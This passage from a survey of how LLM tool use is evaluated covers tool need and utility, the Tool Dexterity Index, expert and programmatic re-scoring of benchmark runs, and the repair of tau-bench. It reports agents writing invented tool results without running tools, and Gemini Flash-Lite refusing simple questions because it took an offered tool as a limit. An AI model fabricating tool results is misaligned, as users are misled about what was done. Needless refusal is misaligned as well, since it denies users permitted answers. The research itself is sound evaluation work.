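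The effect of luck could still be large for GPT-5.5. The open models ran at temperature 0, always picking the most likely next word, but GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, which adds some randomness to the choice. If an item's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, luck alone would produce roughly the whole gap between 0.85 and 0.94. A paragraph with ten independent claims, each 85% likely to be correct, would have a standard deviation of 0.11, which would account for about 0.06 of the 0.09. GPT-5.5 may therefore have missed much less than the table suggests, and if search made little real difference on most items, better judgement about when to search could have gained little.

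Luck also inflates the optimum's call rate, because the optimum calls the tool for even a small gain. For GPT-OSS-120B, the optimum called the tool on 61% of items, but a forced search moved only 31% of items into a higher band. Repeated runs would fix both problems. An evaluator could use half of the runs to decide which condition is better for each item and the other half to score that decision.

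### When the right call depends on the model

GPT-5.5's results on other tasks show how much the value of a tool varies:

| Task | No tool | Forced call | Own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' factual questions (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Short factual questions from BFCL (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Word problems with large numbers (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
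| Multiplying several numbers (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |

On the BFCL questions, such as where the singer Usher was born, forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score by eight points. Each answer was either right or wrong, so the published scores imply that the forced search changed about 11% of the answers from wrong to right and about 19% from right to wrong. Some of those changes will again be due to chance. The experiment also limited each response to 512 tokens, which Wu and colleagues note may understate how much tools help models that can use more tokens.

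The same search tool raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on these questions from 0.38 to 0.76. If an expert marked "search" as the optimal tool for this set, that label would be right for GPT-OSS-120B but, on average, wrong for GPT-5.5. The reference lists and opportunity lists in earlier sections have this weakness because they apply one standard to every model.

On the multiplication task, GPT-5.5 needed the calculator for about 1% of items but used it on two thirds. This is clear overuse, but it did not harm the answers, and a local calculator takes almost no resources to run.

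### Need measured by ten runs

A single success without a tool is weak evidence that a model doesn't need it, because the model may have been lucky. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each item ten times without the tool and counted the tool as needed if the model failed even once. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. They tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator as the tool, and on 817 factual questions, with a search tool. The arithmetic problems ranged from 21 + 59 to chains of more than thirty numbers.

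The models called the tool when they did not need it, or failed to call it when they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic items, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The more common error changed with the subject. Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic items and missed needed ones on only 3.5%, but on the factual questions it made needless calls on 13.2% and missed needed ones on 17.9%. It is therefore hard to say that a model overuses or underuses tools in general.

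The definition of need is strict, because one wrong answer in any run is enough for an item to count as needing the tool. A model that gets an item right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting it right in all ten runs, so the item has about a 40% chance of counting as one that needs a tool. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic items that counted as needing the calculator rose from 26.2% with five runs to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. An evaluator who can tolerate an occasional wrong answer would want a looser rule, and would find fewer missed calls and more needless ones.

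Cheng and colleagues did not force any calls in this comparison, so they measured need but not utility. A needed call in their data may have achieved nothing. This is a real possibility with small models. When Wu and colleagues made Llama3.2-3B-IT use a calculator on word problems, its score fell from 0.18 to 0.02 because it often failed to use the tool properly.

### The Tool Dexterity Index on real data

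The counts from these experiments can be used to compute the Tool Dexterity Index (TDI) for real models, which its designers had not done. The scores below are this reference's own calculation from the arithmetic results of Cheng and colleagues. They use the point values from AlShikh and colleagues' *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025), which gives +1 for optimal use, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, −1 for misuse and 0 for correctly using no tool. The calculation counts every call on a needed item as optimal, which could inflate the scores, since the model may have entered the sum wrongly.

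| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 |

An evaluator might count only the items that need a tool as opportunities. Qwen3-8B has 438 + 140 = 578 of these, so its score is:

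(438 × 1 − 140 × 0.5) / 578 = 368 / 578 = 0.64

Another evaluator might count all 4,000 items and treat a needless call as misuse:

(438 × 1 − 140 × 0.5 − 1,526 × 1) / 4,000 = −1,158 / 4,000 = −0.29

The same arithmetic for the other models gives:

| Model | TDI over needed items | TDI over all items | Called when needed | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | −0.29 | 76% | 45% |
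| Qwen3-4B | −0.04 | −0.13 | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11 | −0.13 | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.12 | −0.21 | 25% | 31% |

Qwen3-8B ranks first by a wide margin on the items that need the tool, but last on all items. Both calculations are defensible, because the published rubric has no row for needless calls. Over all 4,000 items, Qwen3-8B ranks first if the penalty for a needless call is below about 0.39 points and last if it is above about 0.67.

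The last two columns show why the ranking reverses. Qwen3-8B calls the calculator far more often than the other models, whether or not it needs it, so ignoring needless calls inflates its score and penalizing them heavily lowers it sharply. Its calls also depend most on need, with a call rate 31 percentage points higher when it needs the calculator than when it doesn't. Llama-3.2-3B calls slightly more often when it doesn't need the calculator, which is worse than calling at random, yet the TDI over all items ranks it above Qwen3-8B.

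Qwen3-8B's score over all items would have risen from −0.29 to −0.07 if it had never called the tool, although it would then have missed all 578 needed calls.

The maximum TDI over all items equals the share of items that need a tool. It is 0.14 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Llama-3.2-3B, although both models were tested on the same problems. Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't correct for this difference when scores are negative. Qwen3-8B's score would drop to −2.00, because the penalty for its 1,526 needless calls would be divided by only 578, the number of items that need a tool.

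The same calculation ranks the models differently again on the factual questions. Over needed items, Llama-3.1-8B leads with 0.14, followed by Qwen3-4B (0.10), Qwen3-8B (−0.02) and Llama-3.2-3B (−0.11). Over all items, Llama-3.1-8B still leads (−0.11), but Qwen3-4B falls from second to last (−0.20). A good TDI for calculators is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about search. Anyone publishing a score also needs to state how it treats needless calls.

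### Predicting need from inside the model

Running every item ten times takes a lot of compute, but asking a model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues found that the answers changed noticeably with the wording of the question. Asking can also change what the model does next. When Cheng and colleagues had models state whether a tool was necessary before answering, Qwen3-8B changed its decision about whether to call the tool on 49% of the arithmetic items.

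A more promising method is to train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads the question. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method on six models and separated items the model could solve unaided from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

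Cheng and colleagues found a similar signal and used it to force or block calls. On new arithmetic items, mismatches for Qwen3-8B fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. The drop is large, but the classifier was trained on the same kind of labels that define a mismatch, and the result doesn't show that the answers improved. Sun and colleagues, who did check the answers, used their classifier to begin each response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut calls by 38% on average, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Evidently, many of the models' calls had done little to improve their results.

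Utility is harder to predict than need because it depends on what the tool returns. For GPT-OSS-120B on the paragraph task, Wu and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for need but only 0.69 for utility. An evaluator may be able to estimate need from the model alone, but still has to run the tool to learn whether it helps.

### Calls on easy questions

Sun and colleagues also built When2Tool, a benchmark that sorts tasks by difficulty so that evaluators can see where models call tools without good reason. Its fifteen kinds of single-step task include sums, factual questions and predicting what code prints. The hard factual questions are about invented people and events, so no model could have learned the answers from its training data.

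On 750 easy single-step tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, or about two per task. Both models appear to waste most of their calls on questions as simple as what the capital of France is.

But a task that is easy for most models isn't easy for all of them. Without tools, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37% of the easy tasks in the full benchmark, which also includes multi-step tasks, so it probably needed many of its 864 calls. Llama-3.3-70B solved 75% without tools. If it had made all 1,482 of its calls on the tasks it couldn't solve alone, it would have averaged nearly eight calls per task, so most of its calls must have either gone to tasks it could have solved alone or repeated earlier work.

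When the models were told that tools were expensive, Llama-3.3-70B made about half a call fewer per easy task, and its accuracy rose slightly. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy at a rate of 17 points for each call it cut per easy task and 42 points for each call it cut per hard task. The instruction removed useful calls along with useless ones. A rule that counted every call on an "easy" task as a mistake would have given Qwen3-4B a better score even though its accuracy on those tasks fell.

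### Harm without a call

A tool can also lower a model's accuracy when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions from ten subjects, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same subject that couldn't help. For instance, they asked which planet is closest to the Sun while offering a tool that looks up current astronomical data. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with the unneeded tool available.

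| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Questions on which it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Needless calls explain part of Llama's fall, but they can't explain most of Flash-Lite's. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

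No count of calls can detect this. If a needless call counts as misuse, Flash-Lite would have a TDI of −0.08 on these questions and Grok −0.16, so the index would rank Flash-Lite higher even though it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions and Grok answered them all. Sun and colleagues saw a related failure when they told Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. The model described its intention to call tools but never produced a valid call. Its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, but a score that only penalised needless calls would have given it full marks.

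The experiment by Wu and colleagues was poorly suited to detecting such harm, because when a model decided against searching, their program gave it the plain question to answer, much as in the no-tool condition. In most real agents, the tool descriptions stay in the prompt while the model answers. To measure a tool's effect on an agent, an evaluator therefore has to compare complete runs with and without the tool, including those where the tool is available but the agent never calls it.

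Paturi and colleagues put a question that required the tool, with a successful call, before the simple question, but this did not reliably help. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool became available, but lost 232 others. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict what the model may answer worked better, raising the average share of correct answers from 63.5% to 88.0%. However, it also made some models too reluctant to use the tool. On questions that required it, GPT-OSS 20B's rate of tool use fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

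The fall is striking, but it comes from one run per question under each condition, and most of the models date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, including its own, but this is a minor worry because the questions have short, checkable answers and the judge marked its own family of models down heavily. The differences between models matter more. Two of the six were almost unaffected, so offering a tool doesn't always cause the harm, and newer models may not show it.

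### Several tools and several steps

Nearly all these experiments give the model one tool, or a few closely related ones, and a question that takes a single step. The model has to decide whether to call a tool but rarely which one. The findings therefore apply to needless and missed calls, and provide little evidence about choosing the wrong tool, the error that the TDI's misuse penalty was mainly meant for. Most of the models are also small or have successors. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is the strongest model in the four studies, and OpenAI has since released several more capable ones. Such models can answer more questions without tools, so the rates of need above won't carry over to them.

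Sun and colleagues provide some evidence on longer tasks, using 450 three-step chains in which each step requires the result of the previous one. Under neutral instructions, Qwen3-4B made 1,719 tool calls and solved 82.1% of the chains. When told that tools were expensive, it made 83 calls and solved 83.6%, so almost all of its original calls were not needed to reach that solve rate.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B were harder to interpret. Under neutral instructions, it made 985 calls and solved 62.4% of chains. Telling it that tool use was mandatory raised these figures to 1,243 calls and 77.8%, which suggests that it had been calling tools too little. But telling it to use tools sparingly cut the calls to 347 and also raised the share of chains solved, to 67.6%. Instructions evidently change more than the number of calls, so they isolate the effect of tool use less well than removing a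 tool or forcing its use.

Removing or forcing tools gets harder as runs get longer. The receipts task has three points at which the agent could call a tool or do without one, which makes eight combinations to test. Testing each combination ten times would take 80 runs for one task and one model, and a task with ten such points would have 1,024 combinations. The steps also depend on each other. Without `read_file`, the agent has no amounts to convert or add, so removing this tool shows that the whole task depends on it but not whether the agent needed the calculator. To test the calculator, the evaluator has to run the task normally until the agent could use it, save the state, and continue once with the calculator and once without.

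## Expert audits and re-scoring of the same runs

Researchers can find out how often an evaluator is wrong by judging the same runs again. Experts can read the traces and give their own verdicts, or a researcher can apply a corrected scoring program. The agent's behaviour stays fixed, so any change in the score comes from the evaluator.

Such an audit can find wrong verdicts, but it doesn't check whether the tasks are well chosen. Experts could establish from the trace that a program was wrong to fail the receipts run for using `search`, but not whether adding up three receipts is a good test of an agent meant for an accounts department. That would require comparing the tasks with the work such agents actually get.

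### 496 verdicts checked by experts

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks and decide whether the agent had achieved what the user asked for. The researchers compared the experts' judgments with the benchmarks' verdicts. Two of the benchmarks, τ²-Bench and BFCL, score runs mainly with fixed programs. The other two, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, offer agents tools through the Model Context Protocol and use a language model as judge.

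| Benchmark | Basis of the verdict | Model tested | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Final database and required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge with a list of claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Matching of calls and final state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
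| All four | | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out, so an error rate of 18.5% can change a score by less than 18.5 points. τ²-Bench wrongly failed the model on eight tasks and wrongly passed it on three, so correcting these verdicts would raise its score by five tasks out of 112, or about 4.5 points. The paper doesn't give this split for the other benchmarks, so the 29 wrong verdicts on LiveMCPBench could have made the score too high or too low.

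In the main example of a false negative, the user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly gave the total as $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the expected state. But the scoring program required the final message to contain "1628", a total that includes reservations the user was cancelling, so the program marked the run as failed.

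In the main example of a false positive, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent returned neither order and transferred the customer to a human. The run passed because the answer key specified an unchanged database and didn't explicitly require a return.

That pass may have been correct, since the paper doesn't explain why the agent transferred the customer. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar task in its review of τ-bench. A customer with two orders asks for a human because the refund isn't going to PayPal, and in the corrected answer key the agent transfers the customer without returning anything. If the two tasks are the same, the experts were wrong to reject the pass.

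### Kinds of evaluator fault

Vaghasiya and colleagues sort the wrong verdicts into overlapping categories. The first five below affect fixed programs and the last four affect LLM judges.

| Fault | How it leads to a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| Exact matching | The program rejects a correct result over a trivial difference, such as punctuation |
| Over-specified state | The program compares whole records when only some fields matter |
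| Trajectory lock-in | The program accepts only one of several valid routes |
| Annotation error | The answer key is wrong, as with the $1,628 |
| Reward misalignment | The checks leave out something the task requires |
| Rubric drift | The criteria change because a model writes new ones for each evaluation |
| Judge variance | The judge gives different verdicts on the same trace |
| Hallucinated completion | The judge credits a step that the agent never completed |
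| Departure from the published method | The code does something other than the benchmark's paper describes |

LiveMCPBench has several of these faults. Its default code has a model write new criteria for every evaluation, although people had already written steps for each task. The code also uses a weaker judge than the benchmark's paper recommends. The benchmark's score varied by 18.9 points over 23 reruns.

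The categories are useful because each fault needs a different repair, but the paper doesn't report how many wrong verdicts fall into each. It gives only a partial breakdown, for 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks. Of the 25 failed runs, the program labelled 20 as a "state mismatch". Some of those agents had left out a required action, while others had done the job but differed from the answer key in an irrelevant detail. A developer can't tell from the label alone whether to fix the agent or the benchmark.

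### How far the error rates generalise

The researchers tested one model per benchmark, so they can't say whether the wrong verdicts would change the ranking of models. Differences between the benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because τ²-Bench used a different model from the other three. The gap between 9.8% and 13.5% is small enough to be due to chance.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the runs either. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks, so the experts covered all of it, but BFCL has far more than 200 tasks. One passage describes the experts as inspecting "flagged" instances. If suspicious runs were more likely to reach the experts, the error rates are too high.

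The review took 89 hours in total. If all three experts read every trace, each spent less than four minutes per trace on average, which is not much for a long conversation with many tool calls. The paper also does not report how often the experts agreed before they settled their differences.

It isn't clear which tasks the τ²-Bench figure covers, because the paper reports it for the retail domain but the $708 example is about flights. One of the cancelled reservations, XEHM4B, also appears in Cuadron and colleagues' list of faulty airline tasks. They found a different fault in an earlier version of the benchmark, where the answer key specified changing the ticket to the wrong cabin class.

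The audit's main limitation for tool-use scoring is that the experts judged only the outcome. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend scoring tool calls, task completion and the verified outcome separately, but they didn't test whether tool calls can be scored correctly. The wrong verdicts they found are errors in outcome scores, or in process scores used as proxies for outcomes.

### Tool-Veritas

To avoid these faults, the same researchers built the Tool-Veritas benchmark. After each turn, a program checks facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. A language model judges only what a program can't easily check, such as whether the agent communicated well, and the model can't overrule a failed check. If a call fails, the agent has a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records corrected calls separately from those that succeed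 on the first attempt.

Six models each attempted 70 tasks, and the benchmark's verdict matched the experts' in 401 of the 420 runs (95.5%). The benchmark failed the other 19 runs, but the experts passed them.

The agreement is much higher than BFCL's 80%, but it was easier to reach because most of these runs succeeded. The experts passed 365 of the 420, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.83, which is still high. Vaghasiya and colleagues present the result as support for the design, not as a controlled comparison of benchmarks, since the tasks and models differ.

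Even with so few errors, Tool-Veritas distorts the comparison between models:

| Model | Tasks passed by Tool-Veritas | Tasks passed by the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

Sonnet leads GPT-4o-mini by eight tasks on the benchmark but by only two according to the experts, who also put MiniMax-M3 level with Sonnet.

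The team that proposes Tool-Veritas also ran this test, and two of the team's four members work at CoreThink AI, a company. The paper doesn't say whether the experts knew the benchmark's verdict when they gave their own. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison, preferably on tasks it wrote itself.

### Re-scoring 33,583 traces

Reading traces is slow, but a program can re-score thousands of them if it can work out the correct result itself. Bhaskar Gurram, an independent researcher, wrote such a program, called a validator, for *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* and applied it to 33,583 traces from 13 agents. The agents used simulated tools to answer requests about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so the validator can recompute what a correct call would have returned.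 The simulator reproduced all 10,396 stored results that Gurram tested.

The validator works out from the user's request which calls the task requires. It then passes a run only if:

- the agent called all the required tools;
- the calls that ran had the right arguments;
- the agent made the requested changes, such as a new appointment, and no others;
- the answer contains the required values, and every value in it comes from the request or the correct tool results.

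Extra lookups don't count against the agent. The validator therefore measures whether a run was correct, and not whether it was efficient.

The original scoring rule matched words in each answer against the benchmark's stored reference texts. One matching word from the start of the reference could be enough to pass. For example, with the reference "Weather analysis for Mumbai", an answer that mentioned Mumbai would pass whatever temperature it gave. Gurram also had three LLM judges compare each answer with the reference and took the majority verdict. The table shows how the three methods scored the same traces.

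| Model | Word matching | Three LLM judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Each model has 306 traces, except o3-mini, which has 35. The judges' ranking agrees with the validator's more closely than the word-matching ranking does (Kendall's tau of 0.52 versus 0.14). But the judges still placed Gemini-2.0-Flash above GPT-4.1-nano, even though GPT-4.1-nano's validator score is ten times as high.

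The expected sequence of calls that the benchmark stores for each task is not a reliable alternative to the texts as a reference. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator can check, the stored sequence contradicts the request. The program that generated the tasks often picked a value, such as a product or a number of forecast days, at random for the request and then picked again for the answer key. It also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock".

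When Gurram used the stored sequences in place of the requests, average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.5%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed (a tau of 0.90). Faulty keys had lowered the scores without strongly favouring particular models. Word matching left some scores about right but changed the ranking. Both faults matter to an evaluator who needs to know whether an agent is good enough for a job, but one who only wants to choose between agents could tolerate the faulty keys.

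The validator depends on simple, repeatable tools and on requests from 38 templates that a program can read reliably, and few real systems meet these conditions. Gurram also developed it while looking at some of the same traces. To test how much its detailed rules matter, he varied 20 of them one at a time, and no change moved average accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

### Results from tools that never ran

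Gemini-2.0-Flash did so badly under the validator because it executed no tool in 94% of its traces. Instead, it wrote a tool call, an invented result and a final answer in the same response. Word matching couldn't detect this because an invented forecast for Mumbai also contains the word "Mumbai".

In a separate set of runs, most of the agents at least occasionally reported a tool result without having run any tool. The share of traces in which this happened ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases an LLM judge found.

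The harness was largely responsible. When a response contained both a call and a final answer, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could execute. This happened in 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs that were counted as having no tool call. With an interface designed for tool calls, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of runs instead of 61%. The harness also didn't show agents which arguments each tool accepted. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

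So 5.6% is a sound score for those runs, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Gemini-2.0-Flash can't use tools.

Simulating the tools probably didn't cause the invented results. In a small comparison with four OpenAI models on other tasks, agents invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Changing an argument on purpose

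Researchers can also test an evaluator by introducing a mistake and checking whether the score falls. In Gurram's experiment, after the agent wrote its first tool call, a program changed one argument to a wrong but valid one. A request for the weather in London might become a request for the weather in Manchester. The tool ran with the changed argument, and the agent received the result and carried on. Gurram compared each altered run with one in which the same model did the same task without interference.

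Across 1,085 pairs, the change raised the share of runs scored as wrong by the validator from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points. The share rose by only 2.5 points when scored by the three LLM judges, which could be due to chance, and fell by 3.2 points when scored by word matching. In the 376 pairs where all the agent's calls ran without errors after the change, the share rose by 44.7 points when scored by the validator and 9.6 points when scored by the judges.

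The judges saw only the task description and the answer, so a temperature for Manchester looked as plausible as one for London. Even without the change, they had failed two thirds of the runs, which left few passes that the mistake could turn into failures.

Most of the runs that failed first on their arguments also gave wrong answers. Of the 286 runs that went from correct to wrong, 157 failed first on their arguments, and in 135 of those the answer also contained values that the correct tool results didn't support. This matters because the validator fails any run in which the wrong argument is never corrected, and that rule alone could have produced a large effect.

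In 152 of the 157 cases, the agent wrote the correct argument and the interference made it wrong. A score for the agent's choice of arguments should therefore use the call as the agent wrote it, while a score for whether the user got the right answer should use the call that ran.

The experiment also shows that a model can appear robust simply because it rarely uses tools. The change had almost no effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash, which had executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt. An earlier analysis of the same data had reported that the model rejected 95% of the mistakes.

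The choice of evaluator also affected a conclusion about safety. Gurram had tested a monitor that stops an agent from answering after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. For GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8% under word matching. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut it to 37.1%, so most of the reduction came from answering less often. Under the validator, the monitor did no better than chance. Without the monitor, the agent had got 100 of the 186 withheld tasks wrong, while a random choice of 186 would have included about 130 wrong ones.

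### When people agree and are wrong

Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's traces as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 91 (Fleiss' kappa 0.877). The validator could check 85 of the traces, and its verdict differed from the majority label on 18. When Gurram compared those 18 with the recomputed tool results, the validator was right in 16 cases, the people were right in none, and two were unclear. In one of the unclear cases, the agent had named an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

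The labellers agreed with one another because they had all used the same uninformative references as the LLM judges. In eight of the disputed traces, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had rightly refused to do something, such as book an occupied time slot, and the labellers marked it wrong because the references were written as if it had done so.

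But the score of 16 to 0 overstates how reliable the validator is. One person settled the disputes, using the same recomputed results that the validator bases its verdicts on, which gave the validator an advantage. Nobody checked the 67 traces on which the validator and the people agreed, and both could be wrong. The score is still convincing evidence against the labels, because whether an agent ran a tool, or reported the temperature the tool returned, is a matter of fact.

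The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit could see the tool results, so they should have avoided this problem. They could still have missed a rule in the benchmark's policy, as they may have in the case of the customer who wanted to return two orders.

### A lost decimal point and a reversed decision

Small programming errors can have large effects on scores. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax law or company policy. In one test of tax calculations without tools, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the amount, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and rejected it, although the reference answer was $259,487. The program also rejected every correct answer of zero. Fixing both errors and re-scoring the same responses raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or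 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for the three models tested. GPT-6 Luna fell from first place to last, although the models' scores were close both before and after the fixes.

Xiao and Cai also gave evaluators made-up runs containing known mistakes. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budget covers it. Replies that gave the right totals but reversed all three budget decisions received full marks, while changing one total by a dollar cut the score to 0.25. In WorkArena++, another office benchmark, a task required a gap of at most one hour between two appointments, but its check allowed 24 hours.

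These tests show that the evaluator can't detect such mistakes, and they don't require an expert to read hundreds of traces. Because the researchers wrote the runs themselves, the tests don't show how often real agents make these mistakes and go unpenalized. Researchers could test an evaluator of tool use the same way, by taking a good trace, adding a needless call or swapping a tool, and checking that the score falls.

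### How τ-bench was repaired

Researchers have audited τ-bench more thoroughly than most tool-use benchmarks. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed all 50 airline tasks and all 115 shop tasks. They estimate that faults in the benchmark limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. In one shop task, the answer key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In one airline task, it required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking.

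Cuadron and colleagues also found the instructions too vague in 31 of the airline tasks and 53 of the shop tasks. One simulated customer, for instance, asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file. The researchers corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and published the result as τ-Bench Verified. They then tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, revised | Shop, original | Shop, revised |
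|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last to first on the airline tasks. But the revised version gave agents clearer requests, so these scores come from new runs, and part of the increase may reflect easier tasks rather than the removal of wrong verdicts. Xiao and Cai distinguish these cases in their own revisions, since a corrected answer key or scoring program can be applied to old responses but a changed question requires new ones.

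The number of corrected tasks also overstates the number of wrong verdicts. Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to 24 airline tasks and 18 shop tasks, but some could not have changed the result. One correction removed an unnecessary calculation from the answer key, and another allowed the agent to cancel two orders in either sequence. τ-bench compares final databases, not the steps the agent took, so neither correction would turn a failure into a pass.

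The same feature of the scoring weakens another of their findings, which seems to support a heavier penalty for mistakes such as a wrong refund. Each extra or missing call that changes the database lowered the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task, compared with 1% to 19% for calls that only look something up. The scoring itself would produce most of this difference, because an unexpected refund nearly always makes the final database wrong and an extra lookup never does.

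Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) deals with the faults by excluding the affected tasks. According to HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known issues. This count is probably not independent of *SABER*, which the page links to and which has the same number of airline corrections. The best accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 tasks without known issues, which HAL covers in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

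If both figures come from the same set of runs, the agent that scored 83.1% on the clean tasks passed at most about a third of the other 24. Wrong answer keys would explain such a low rate, but those tasks may also be more difficult. Complicated tasks are harder to solve and harder to write a correct key for, so removing the tasks with faulty keys may leave an easier test.

Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, repaired airline, shop and telecom tasks in a new version, τ³-Bench. Sierra credits Amazon's audit and suggestions from users, including several from Anthropic. Barres, one of the developers of τ²-Bench, dates the release to 18 March 2026. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, the new version includes more than 75 repairs.

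The new version also added banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. At release, the best model completed about 25% of these tasks, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. In Sierra's comparison of text and voice agents on other customer-service tasks, text agents that reason before answering reached about 85%. The choice of tasks therefore affected scores more than most of the repairs did. Comparing each set of tasks with the requests of a company's customers could show which is closer to its real customer service, but checking verdicts can't.

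In the banking tasks, correct runs could also fail because the evaluator compared databases that included a log of the agent's tool calls, so even a harmless extra lookup could count as an error. Xiao and Cai confirmed this by replaying the expected calls for one task and adding a request for a list of accounts. The run failed in the original release and passed in version 1.0.1, which corrected the fault. Scores on these tasks are therefore comparable only within the same version, and an agent could have scored lower in the original release just for double-checking its work.

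## Agreement between raters and stability across repeated runs

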